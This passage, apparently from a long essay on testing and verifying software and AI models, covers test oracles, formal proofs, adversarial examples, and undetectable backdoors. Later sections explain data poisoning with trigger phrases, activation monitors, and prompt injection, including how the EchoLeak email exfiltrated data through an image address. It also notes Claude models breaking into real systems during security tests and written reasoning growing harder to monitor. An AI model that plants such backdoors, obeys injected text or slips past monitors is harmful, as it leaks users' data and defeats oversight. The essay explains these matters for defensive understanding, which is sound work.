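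A fuzzer that makes random changes to ordinary videos is very unlikely to produce such a frame, but someone reading the code can notice that one number has two meanings without trying any videos. The case also shows why testers should be careful with coverage figures, which mean only that the tests executed a line with some values. Here, five million executions of the line had not triggered the failure.

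### The test oracle problem

A tester who happens on an input that makes a system fail must still recognise the failure. A test oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour seen in a test was correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys research on how to obtain one. A crash needs no special oracle, because it is wrong in almost any program. For other failures, testers can compare the behaviour with a formal specification, or derive an expectation from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. If they have neither, a person must judge each result.

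The mail assistant can fail without any symptom that a fuzzer would detect. Suppose the user knows two Marias, a colleague and a supplier, and asks the assistant to send Maria the draft budget. The user means the colleague, but the assistant sends it to the supplier. The address is valid, the attachment opens, the mail server accepts the message and every function returns successfully. Even with a complete log, a tester couldn't recognize the mistake without knowing which Maria the user meant.

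Testers can build partial oracles for such cases. If the company requires draft budgets to stay inside the company, a program can check that the recipient's address is internal. A tester can also word the same request in several ways and check that the recipient stays the same, a technique called metamorphic testing. This detects an assistant that picks one Maria for some wordings and the other Maria for others, but the test passes if the assistant picks the supplier every time. Comparing two programs, as researchers did with web servers, also misses a mistake that both programs make. A second AI model could review each outgoing message, but it would need information about the user's contacts and what the user wanted, and it might also be wrong.

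Reading the code doesn't remove the problem, because a static analyser needs a rule too. Nearly every program needs the same rule against passing unchecked user input to a database query, so a vendor can write it once. But whether a manager may approve their own expense claim depends on the company. SRLabs, a security consultancy, sees the greatest risk in this kind of business logic. It reports that AI review tools still struggle to infer the rules a system is supposed to obey, and that often nobody can explain what AI-written code was meant to do.

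For changes that affect authorisation, identity, payments or policy, SRLabs recommends that developers write down the intended rules and add at least one test in which a forbidden action must fail. It also recommends having a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool. These measures give both a code reader and a test something to check against. If a developer writes down that "nobody may approve their own claim", for example, a scanner can compare the code with what the company intended, though it may still miss violations.

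### What people can prove about particular programs

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides a property of behaviour for all programs, but someone can still prove the property for many particular programs. In formal verification, a person or a machine writes a specification and then a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, which is routine even though finding the proof can be extremely hard.

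For a long time, proving a program correct took too much work to be practical for most software. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of C code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of program, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would change this, because their mistakes do little harm when they write proofs. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

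This prediction held up well. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods firm. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

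The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, which already had small test programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to each library. Anthropic and Theorem turned each of 239 test programs into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, an illegal use of memory or a failed internal check, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed them. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

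There are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs of that size, compared with the 10^500 prompts. So a huge number of inputs makes it impractical to test every one, but doesn't necessarily rule out a proof. A proof can cover all the inputs together, just as a proof about triangles can cover every triangle. It requires an exact description of how the program behaves and an exact statement of what it must not do.

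The guarantee is only as broad as those descriptions. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and servers use other kinds of processor, so they run different compiled code. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. A library that passed could still give a wrong answer, as long as it then exited normally. A proof that Log4j never crashes would not have protected against Log4Shell, in which the library did what its programmers intended.

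A specification can require more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved properties of libsignal, the code that implements the Signal messaging protocol. These properties include authentication and forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proofs cover the unmodified code, down to the level of machine instructions. The checker accepted the agents' proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but the result also depends on some 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

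Even a perfect proof about Signal's encryption cannot establish that a message goes to the right person. In March 2025, the editor of *The Atlantic* reported that senior US officials had accidentally added him to a Signal group in which they discussed air strikes in Yemen. Signal delivered the messages securely to every member of the group, including him, and the specification contained nothing about whom the officials had meant to include.

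Mistakes also occur where verified code depends on parts that were not verified. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems whose developers had proved them correct. By reviewing and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs were mostly in the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, with others in the specifications and verification tools, and none in the verified protocols. One system encoded requests incorrectly, which made it possible to inject commands through the same kind of confusion between data and instructions as in SQL injection.

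Three research systems are a small sample, but as one would expect, the mistakes were in the proofs' assumptions, not in the proofs themselves. Spectre was a larger example, since it undermined the assumption that a processor leaves no trace of work it has discarded.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares bug reports with proofs. A bug report needs only one input on which the program fails, and anyone can try that input. A proof covers all inputs, but an error in the definitions, the model of the machine or the checker invalidates it. Proving facts about compiled code, as both Anthropic and Google DeepMind did, at least removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles wants people to say which properties they have proved instead of describing software as "formally verified".

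Verification projects such as seL4 underwent years of review by other researchers. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, and few people will look as closely at each of the thousands that now appear. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells formal verification, makes a similar point about an experiment by Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code. Cherny had a Claude model write a formal description of some of Anthropic's code, and got 16 proposed repairs from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but a run like this does not show that the code is correct, because someone still has to decide whether the formal description captures what the code is supposed to do.

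### How much the tools find

Most software has no such proof, so its users depend on tools that may miss faults. Measuring how many they miss is hard because nobody has a full list of the faults in a large program. Researchers therefore test these tools on known faults or plant new ones.

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free tools and one commercial tool on 27 projects with 192 known vulnerabilities. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them, even though such tools had done well on artificial examples. Combining tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but also flagged 15 percentage points more of the code. The tools were rule-based, so the results are weak evidence of how well an AI model would do.

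The US defence research agency DARPA planted faults for its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Most finalists combined language models with fuzzing and other conventional tools. In the August 2025 final, their systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities, about four in five, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real ones that the organisers had not planted. The average cost per task was about $152. These figures are for all the teams together, so no single system did as well. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

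The highest figure for 2026 is the 85% that Anthropic reports for the CyberGym benchmark. In CyberGym's standard task, however, the model receives a description of the vulnerability and has to produce an input that triggers it. A scanner examining new code has no such description, so the share of unknown faults that a model would find unaided is probably well below 85%.

Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a more realistic trial, though it gives no detection rate. Eleven of the security company's experts spent a month and more than 500 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview on tasks that included scanning source code, analysing compiled programs and writing exploits. The model produced many findings, but only a fraction proved to be real exposures once the experts had checked whether an attacker could reach them and whether other defences already blocked them. With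 the same prompt, the number and severity of the findings varied by as much as 30% from one run to the next.

Tenable concludes that conventional tools should remain the core of a security programme, but it sells security tools and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The variation between runs is still a practical concern, because a team that scans once may miss something that a second scan would have found. If a scan has a 70% chance of finding a particular fault, three independent scans will all miss it less than 3% of the time. But scans with the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misses a kind of fault once may well miss it every time.

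Better models clearly miss fewer faults of some kinds. They can find faults that nobody has written a rule for, such as a missing access check, and faults that appear only on extremely rare inputs, as in FFmpeg. They have also made it practical to prove that some programs contain no fault of a given kind, which scanning cannot show. Tenable found that Mythos Preview discovered the same kinds of flaw as a human tester, but more of them and much faster. This suggests that the gains so far are mainly in faults that a patient expert could have found by reading the code.

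No one knows how many of those bugs remain. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each better model exposes more bugs that earlier tools could not reach, and points out that years of fuzzing never "finished" OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE has a commercial interest in vulnerability discovery, but its argument fits the measurements of fuzzing, in which the remaining bugs were always the rarer ones. Still, any one version of a program has a finite number of such bugs, and proofs can eliminate whole classes of them.

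More capable models help less when the problem is a missing rule. A model can infer that customers should not see each other's invoices, since that holds for nearly every shop. It can also prompt the developers for a rule it cannot infer. But it cannot determine from the mail assistant's code which Maria the user will mean next year, or whether the company will then allow the supplier to see its budget.

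## When behaviour is stored in a trained model instead of in code

Even after a company has written down its rules, a scanner may be unable to tell whether the mail assistant will follow them. Suppose the company decides that the assistant must ask the user before it sends a file to an outside address. A programmer could put this rule in the sending tool:

`if is_outside(recipient): ask_user()`

A reviewer can read this branch, and a static analyser can check that no file leaves without passing it. If the developers instead state the rule in the system prompt, or train the model on examples of assistants that ask first, the assistant will usually ask because its weights make that the likely next step. But no line of code determines whether it will ask for a given email.

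### The same code with different weights

The program that runs a language model mostly does arithmetic. It converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies these by matrices of weights, applies a few simple functions, and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for every possible next token. A toy version needs only three weights:

`ask = (w1 * outside + w2 * urgent + b) > 0`

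Here `outside` is 1 if the recipient is outside the company and 0 otherwise, and `urgent` is 1 if the request sounds urgent and 0 otherwise. With `w1 = 2`, `w2 = 0` and `b = -1`, the sum is 1 for every outside recipient and −1 for every colleague, so the program asks exactly when the company wants it to. If `w2` is −2 instead, the sum for an urgent request to send a file outside is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and the program sends the file without asking. The line of code is the same in both cases, and it multiplies, adds and compares correctly.

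A reviewer could spot the problem in the numbers when there were only three weights and two named inputs. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody chose them individually. A training program adjusted them little by little until the model predicted its training text well. Most parts of the network also take their inputs from other parts, and these inputs have no names.

A scanner that reads only the surrounding code therefore reveals almost nothing about what the model will do. It can show which tools the model may call and what instructions the system prompt contains. But replacing the weights with others of the same shape may completely change the assistant's behaviour without changing any of this. Fuzzers have a related problem. Nearly every email passes through the same lines of the program that runs the model, so after the first email a fuzzer has little new code to reach.

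### Adversarial examples

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in image classifiers, which are networks that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a picture could make an accurate network assign the wrong label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. If *f* is the classifier and *x* is a picture it labels correctly, an adversarial example is a picture *x*′ for which

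‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The expression on the left is the distance between the two pictures, and ε is a small limit on it. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single number in the picture. If each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and ε allows a change of one step, nobody could see the difference. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses much the same definition. Researchers still disagree about why such pictures exist.

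Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even if the other has a different number of layers or was trained on different pictures. This suggests that the networks share the cause. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour. In a weighted sum, many small changes add up if each goes in the direction that raises the total. One typical picture size is 150,528 numbers. If the weights are equally large, changing every number by 1/255 of its range can shift the sum as much as changing 590 of them across their whole range.

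*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks fooled by adversarial examples have learned something true about the pictures. A feature, in the paper's sense, is any quantity that can be computed from a picture *x*, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *g* is useful if *y*·*g*(*x*) is positive on average, which means it tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if the average of *y*·*g*(*x* + δ) is still positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each picture. Some features are useful but not robust. They help classify ordinary pictures, but changes that people cannot see make them indicate the wrong class. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these features as readily as robust ones.

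To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

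When the experimenters chose the new classes at random, the networks labelled 63.3% of the normal pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures got 95.3%. In a harder version, the experimenters gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would learn to give wrong answers. The network trained this way still labelled 43.7% correctly. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

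This is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are only accidents of a particular training set, which is roughly what Ilyas and colleagues mean by "bugs". However, they acknowledge that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that did not exploit useful features, so theirs cannot be the only explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points instead to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and the features overlap. Some of the fragile features may also be less foreign to human perception than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial pictures. For most of the pictures, they guessed correctly well above chance.

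Whichever explanation is right, adversarial examples are closer to what McGraw calls a flaw, because the designers chose a training objective that rewards only accuracy on ordinary pictures. They are not bugs in his sense, since the classifier's code has no faulty line for a reviewer to find. The objective is in the training code, so a reviewer who knew this research could predict that the network would have adversarial examples, but not which pictures they would be.

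The training objective also does not require the network to ignore changes that people cannot see. Developers can add this requirement through adversarial training, which penalises the network for its largest error on any permitted version of each picture. They then have to specify which changes are permitted, and the network may lose some accuracy because it can no longer rely on fragile features. These features can be useful and still be unsafe, like the Windows Metafile feature, which also worked as intended.

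### What a proof about a network can cover

As with ordinary software, some proofs about networks cover more inputs than anyone could test. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. For a chosen picture *x*₀ with the correct label *c*, it requires that

*f*(*x*) = *c* for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε.

In other words, *x*₀ has no adversarial example within distance ε. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 numbers. If each may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3^3,072, or about 10^1,465, versions of the picture. A verifier can cover all of them at once by calculating with ranges.

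Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how a verifier loses precision when it treats related values as independent. Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and that a network computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, then adds the two results. Both *y*₁ and *y*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the verifier concludes that their sum lies between −4 and 4. But *x*₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the sum stays below 3, although it always does.

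Better verifiers keep track of how each layer depends on the original input, which gives the correct range here. If the ranges are still too wide, they split the problem into cases. Many networks consist of neurons that output the larger of their input and zero. In each case the verifier fixes whether a particular neuron outputs zero, which makes the calculation exact for that neuron. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for all of them. The difficulty is the amount of work, not Rice's theorem, since such a network always finishes its calculation.

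*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks used in an annual competition for verifiers, which give an idea of the scale these tools attempt. One benchmark includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million learned numbers. Tools may attempt proofs about any network on the list, but its inclusion doesn't mean they succeed. Another benchmark contains vision transformers, which are related in design to language models. Its creators reduced the transformers to two and three layers because they are hard to verify, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

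Memory also limits verifiers, which usually have to hold all of a network's weights, plus matrices for the ranges, on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two processors and completed a proof about an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers. Dividing the weights helps, but language models have billions or even trillions of them.

Apart from the problem of size, local robustness is too narrow a property because it covers only inputs close to a single input. A proof about one picture doesn't establish anything about the next. For text, it is also hard to find a useful measure of how close two inputs are. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an email, while two emails with no words in common can contain the same request.

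The competition's text benchmark shows how researchers work around this. It starts with sentences, including questions asking whether a chatbot is a robot, and adds generated variants with the same meaning. A language model converts each sentence to numbers, and a separate small network classifies the sentence from a 30-number version of that output. The verifier must show that the small network gives the right class for every point in a box that contains all the variants. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

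A company might want to prove that the mail assistant never obeys a stranger's email. The proof would have to cover every possible combination of email, request, memory and file that the assistant might process. It would also need a precise definition of "obeys", because if the user asks the assistant to find out what Maria needs and send it to her, the assistant should follow the request in her email.

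Precise properties are easier to state when the inputs are a few physical quantities than when the input is an email, which has no comparable set of measurements. One benchmark in the competition consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and engineers have written ten properties that the advice should satisfy.

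### Hidden triggers

Unlike adversarial examples, which arise without anyone intending them, a backdoor is a weakness that someone plants in a model. The model then behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on real applications and finds nothing wrong, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

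Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and that nobody can feasibly detect it just by trying inputs and looking at the results. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a second component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, this component sets the output. Otherwise, the original model does. A tester without the key who found an input on which the original and backdoored models differ would have forged a signature, so more testing doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a network of about four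 layers can perform the check for some signature schemes, so the backdoor can be in the weights, with nothing suspicious in the code.

An inspector with access to those weights might still notice the extra component. But for two simpler kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone with all the weights and training data cannot feasibly distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one. The trainer runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, which is also the basis of much encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The proof for the other kind requires a different assumption.

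This result also limits verifiers. Suppose a training method produces networks with no adversarial examples, and a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor, which gives every input an adversarial example. A fast verifier that could regularly prove the clean networks robust would distinguish them from the backdoored ones, for which no correct proof exists. The backdoor would then be detectable, so no such verifier can exist.

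The stronger theorem does not cover language models, which have many layers and go through much more training after their random start. It shows that inspecting the weights can fail in principle, not that it must fail for a given model. Some defences do not require detecting the backdoor. For example, the bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure, although producing such a proof takes far more work than the training alone. The bank could also add noise to each input, which disables backdoors that depend on changes smaller than the noise, but a trainer who expects this can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

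An attacker may not need to control the training, because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting harmful examples in training data is called data poisoning. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

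Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to do this, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, against 0.0035% for the smallest models trained on the standard amount. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

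In further experiments, Souly and colleagues trained existing models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The models behaved normally without the trigger, and usually did so even when the input contained a similar phrase. A tester who tries a similar phrase therefore gets little sign that the trigger is close. In ordinary code, a fuzzer can often approach a fault in steps, by finding inputs that reach new code.

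The result is convincing for the model sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, but the setting is narrow. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to notice. A backdoor that made an agent quietly forward certain files might require more examples. The study also did not test whether the backdoors would survive a realistic version of the further training that developers use to make models helpful and safe before release. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest models in the study were small by the standards of 2026. Still, the study shows that a developer cannot dismiss poisoning just because the harmful share of the data is tiny.

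### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's weights can't be read line by line like code, but researchers can observe what the network computes. As a model processes an email, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. If they fully succeeded, an inspector could explain a model's behaviour from its parts, much as a programmer explains a program, and could look for unwanted tendencies before anyone used the model.

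Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards such a complete explanation, but by December 2026 it was focusing more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour in its current models and to catch it as it happens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

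One way to inspect a model is to translate its internal activity into words. A tool called the Jacobian lens does this by estimating how small changes in an intermediate layer's activations affect the model's output, and averaging these effects over many text positions. The result is a fixed formula for converting that layer's activations into words. If the mail assistant's model internally represents an address as outside the company but this doesn't appear in its output, the lens might produce a word such as "external".

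The averages are noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, largely discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. An inspector still cannot assume that every word on the list influenced the model's action, or that a missing word means the model did not represent the idea. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. The text is easier to read than a list of words but hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what the activations mean.

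Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as those in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Interpretability can help investigators work out which circumstances led a model to act as it did.

Interpretability is also needed more because the usual alternative, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

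A monitor that reads activations is a form of dynamic analysis, since it observes the model on one input at a time. It may flag an email that the assistant is processing, but it cannot establish how the assistant will treat future emails. A backdoor may leave no visible sign in the activations until its trigger appears. The theorems about undetectable backdoors do not rule out catching it at that moment, because they apply to people who examine a model without having seen the trigger. To stop the assistant in time, however, the monitor would have to recognise the resulting activity as abnormal, even though its developers may never have seen an example.

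## Prompt injection: when a model cannot tell instructions from data

An attacker can misuse the mail assistant without planting a backdoor in its weights. Developers train language models to follow instructions in ordinary prose, so anyone who can get text in front of the model can write instructions for it. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to give one.

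The security company Preamble says it privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022. Riley Goodside later showed on Twitter that users of applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3 could type text that made the model ignore the developer's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the term on 12 September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Later that year, Perez and Ribeiro divided the attacks into those that make the model do a different task and those that make it reveal its hidden instructions, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

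### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the system. For example, a customer might type a message that gets a shop's chatbot to promise a 50% discount, even though its system prompt allows at most 10%. The customer is allowed to ask the chatbot questions but not to change the shop's prices.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions where the system will read them during someone else's task. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) describes an attack in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its own rules. Microsoft (2025) lists emails, shared documents and the results of tool calls as other routes. The instructions may be invisible to the user, for instance white text on a white background. They need no special file format, and can also be placed in images, audio or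 video if the model processes them.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is usually the user, who wants the output. A jailbreak can succeed against a model with no tools or private data, whereas a prompt injection requires a system that combines text from people with different rights. An injected request may also be one that no safety training would teach a model to refuse. For example, sending someone a draft budget is harmless in itself, and becomes a security failure only because a stranger asked for it.

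People use these terms loosely. Reddy and Gujral, for example, list a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak as an example of prompt injection. The distinction is still useful because the victims differ. Jailbreaks are better known, but Microsoft considers indirect attacks more dangerous because an outsider can use one to reach confidential data.

Microsoft counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, for example by leaking data or causing an action that the user did not intend. Developers include text in a model's input so that it will influence the output, and this influence often does no harm.

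### The NCSC's argument

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection does not have the same kind of cure as SQL injection, though Willison's analogy might suggest it does. The NCSC, the government agency that advises British organisations on security, published the argument in December 2025.

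The first premise is that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, which is why a parameterised query can keep them apart.

A language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens and computes which token is likely to come next.

David C concludes that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, and that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. Detecting injections, marking untrusted text and training models to prioritise the developer's instructions all try to add a boundary between instructions and data that the technology lacks. Developers should therefore treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit the damage it can do. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

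A language model can treat an email differently from its developer's instructions, even though it works by predicting the next token. Developers put markers around each kind of text and train the model on examples, so modern models distinguish them to some extent. However, a database separates the command from the value by construction, for every possible input, whereas a model learns the separation from examples, and nobody can prove that it will hold for the next email. A designer could feed emails in through a separate input, but the model would still have to learn from examples what the separation means.

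Even if a model always knew who had written each word, it would still have to decide which of that person's requests to follow. The mail assistant has to send Maria the draft budget when she asks for it, but it should not send her everyone's salaries, even if she asks for both in the same sentence. The shop's database should never treat a customer's name as a command. The mail assistant's user, however, wants it to act on some of what it reads, so a strict rule against following instructions in emails would make it much less useful.

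David C's article is too optimistic in describing SQL injection as now rare in websites. The flaw is still near the top of MITRE's ranking, and the attacks on Ghost took place in 2026. This doesn't weaken the argument about language models. SQL injection has persisted despite a reliable fix, which suggests that prompt injection will also be around for a long time.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

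One response to the NCSC's argument is to train the model to distinguish instructions from data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes a method that ranks the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from tools and web pages.

The researchers generated training examples in which a lower-ranked instruction, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish, was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and trained the model to follow it. In other examples the instructions conflicted, and they trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. To simplify the problem, they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. That would prevent many injections, but it would also teach the mail assistant to ignore Maria's request for the budget.

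The training made GPT-3.5 considerably more resistant, even to kinds of attack that the examples did not include. Wallace and colleagues still expected the model to be vulnerable to powerful attacks.

Microsoft's Spotlighting technique changes the input text instead of the model. The program may put random markers before and after an email, insert a special symbol between its words, or convert it to an encoding that the model can read. The system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text.

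Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic because they make attacks less likely to succeed but may not stop all of them. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, for example by removing every image from an outside website before the program displays a reply. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but describes deterministic detection of indirect injection as an open research problem.

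The benefit of making a model less likely to obey injected instructions depends on who is sending them. Suppose training reduces the chance that an assistant obeys a hostile email to one in 1,000. A user who rarely receives such emails is then fairly safe. But an attacker who emails 10,000 assistants, each with that chance of obeying, can still expect about ten to obey, and sending the emails that fail costs almost nothing.

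### The confused deputy

The term "deputy" in the NCSC's argument comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept statistics on which language features they used. They could also have the compiler write debugging information to a file of their choice.

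The same directory contained the company's billing records, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the records with debugging information.

A confused deputy is a privileged component that is induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. The compiler acted partly for the company and partly for the customer. When it opened a file, it had no way to indicate to the operating system which of them it was acting for.

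The developers could have added a list of forbidden file names, but they would have had to keep it complete as the system changed. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references to files that also carry the right to use them. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. The compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics. This works for every request because whoever makes the request also supplies the authority to carry it out.

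Doing the same inside a language model is hard. The compiler had one piece of code that opened the customer's file and another that opened its own, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The mail assistant's model computes a tool call from the system prompt, the request, the notes in memory and the emails together. The call does not reliably record which of these texts led to it, so the sending tool cannot check who authorized a message. This is why David C considers the classical confused deputy fixable but calls language models inherently confusable.

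However, Hardy's remedy changed the rules around the compiler, so the compiler did not have to recognise a trick. Developers can change the rules around a model too. David C quotes a simple proposal from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the user's files, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email couldn't search them either, even if the email tricked it into trying. The drawback is that the assistant couldn't look up the draft budget after reading Maria's email, unless Maria already had access to it.

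### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately reported that an outsider could steal this information by sending an email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection that extracted data from an AI system in commercial use. Researchers extracted the data, and Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had done the same.

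The attacker had no access to Copilot, which only members of the organisation could use, but sent an employee an email that looked like a business message asking its recipient to do something. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

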